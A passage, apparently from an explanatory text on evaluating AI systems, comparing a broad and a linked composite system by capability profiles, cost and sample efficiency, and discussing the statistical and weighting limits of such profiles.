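| 50% | 69% | 50% |

A customer who only wants letters translated and chess positions analysed should buy the broad composite, which is cheaper and better at both tasks. A customer with many documents like the Russian chess manual should probably buy the linked one. A customer who expects new kinds of work should probably buy the linked one too, because it needs far fewer examples for each new task.

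Profiles have their own weaknesses. The entry for two-skill tasks is based on only 20 tasks, so a score of 10 out of 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and detecting small differences would take several hundred tasks. The cost of a new task depends on which tasks the testers choose to add. If they add only board games, a composite that contains MuZero's training method will look far more adaptable than if they add legal work.

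A profile also doesn't always give a ranking. A customer can turn it into one meaningful number by weighting the entries to match their work, but customers with different work would need different weights. The weights stop mattering only when one composite is at least as good as the other on every entry, which is less common than it sounds. For example, if the linked composite acquired the extra component, it would cover 80 tasks, still solve 10 two-skill tasks and still learn new ones from 100 examples. It would match or beat the broad composite on everything except cost, since the same test would cost £140 instead of £80.
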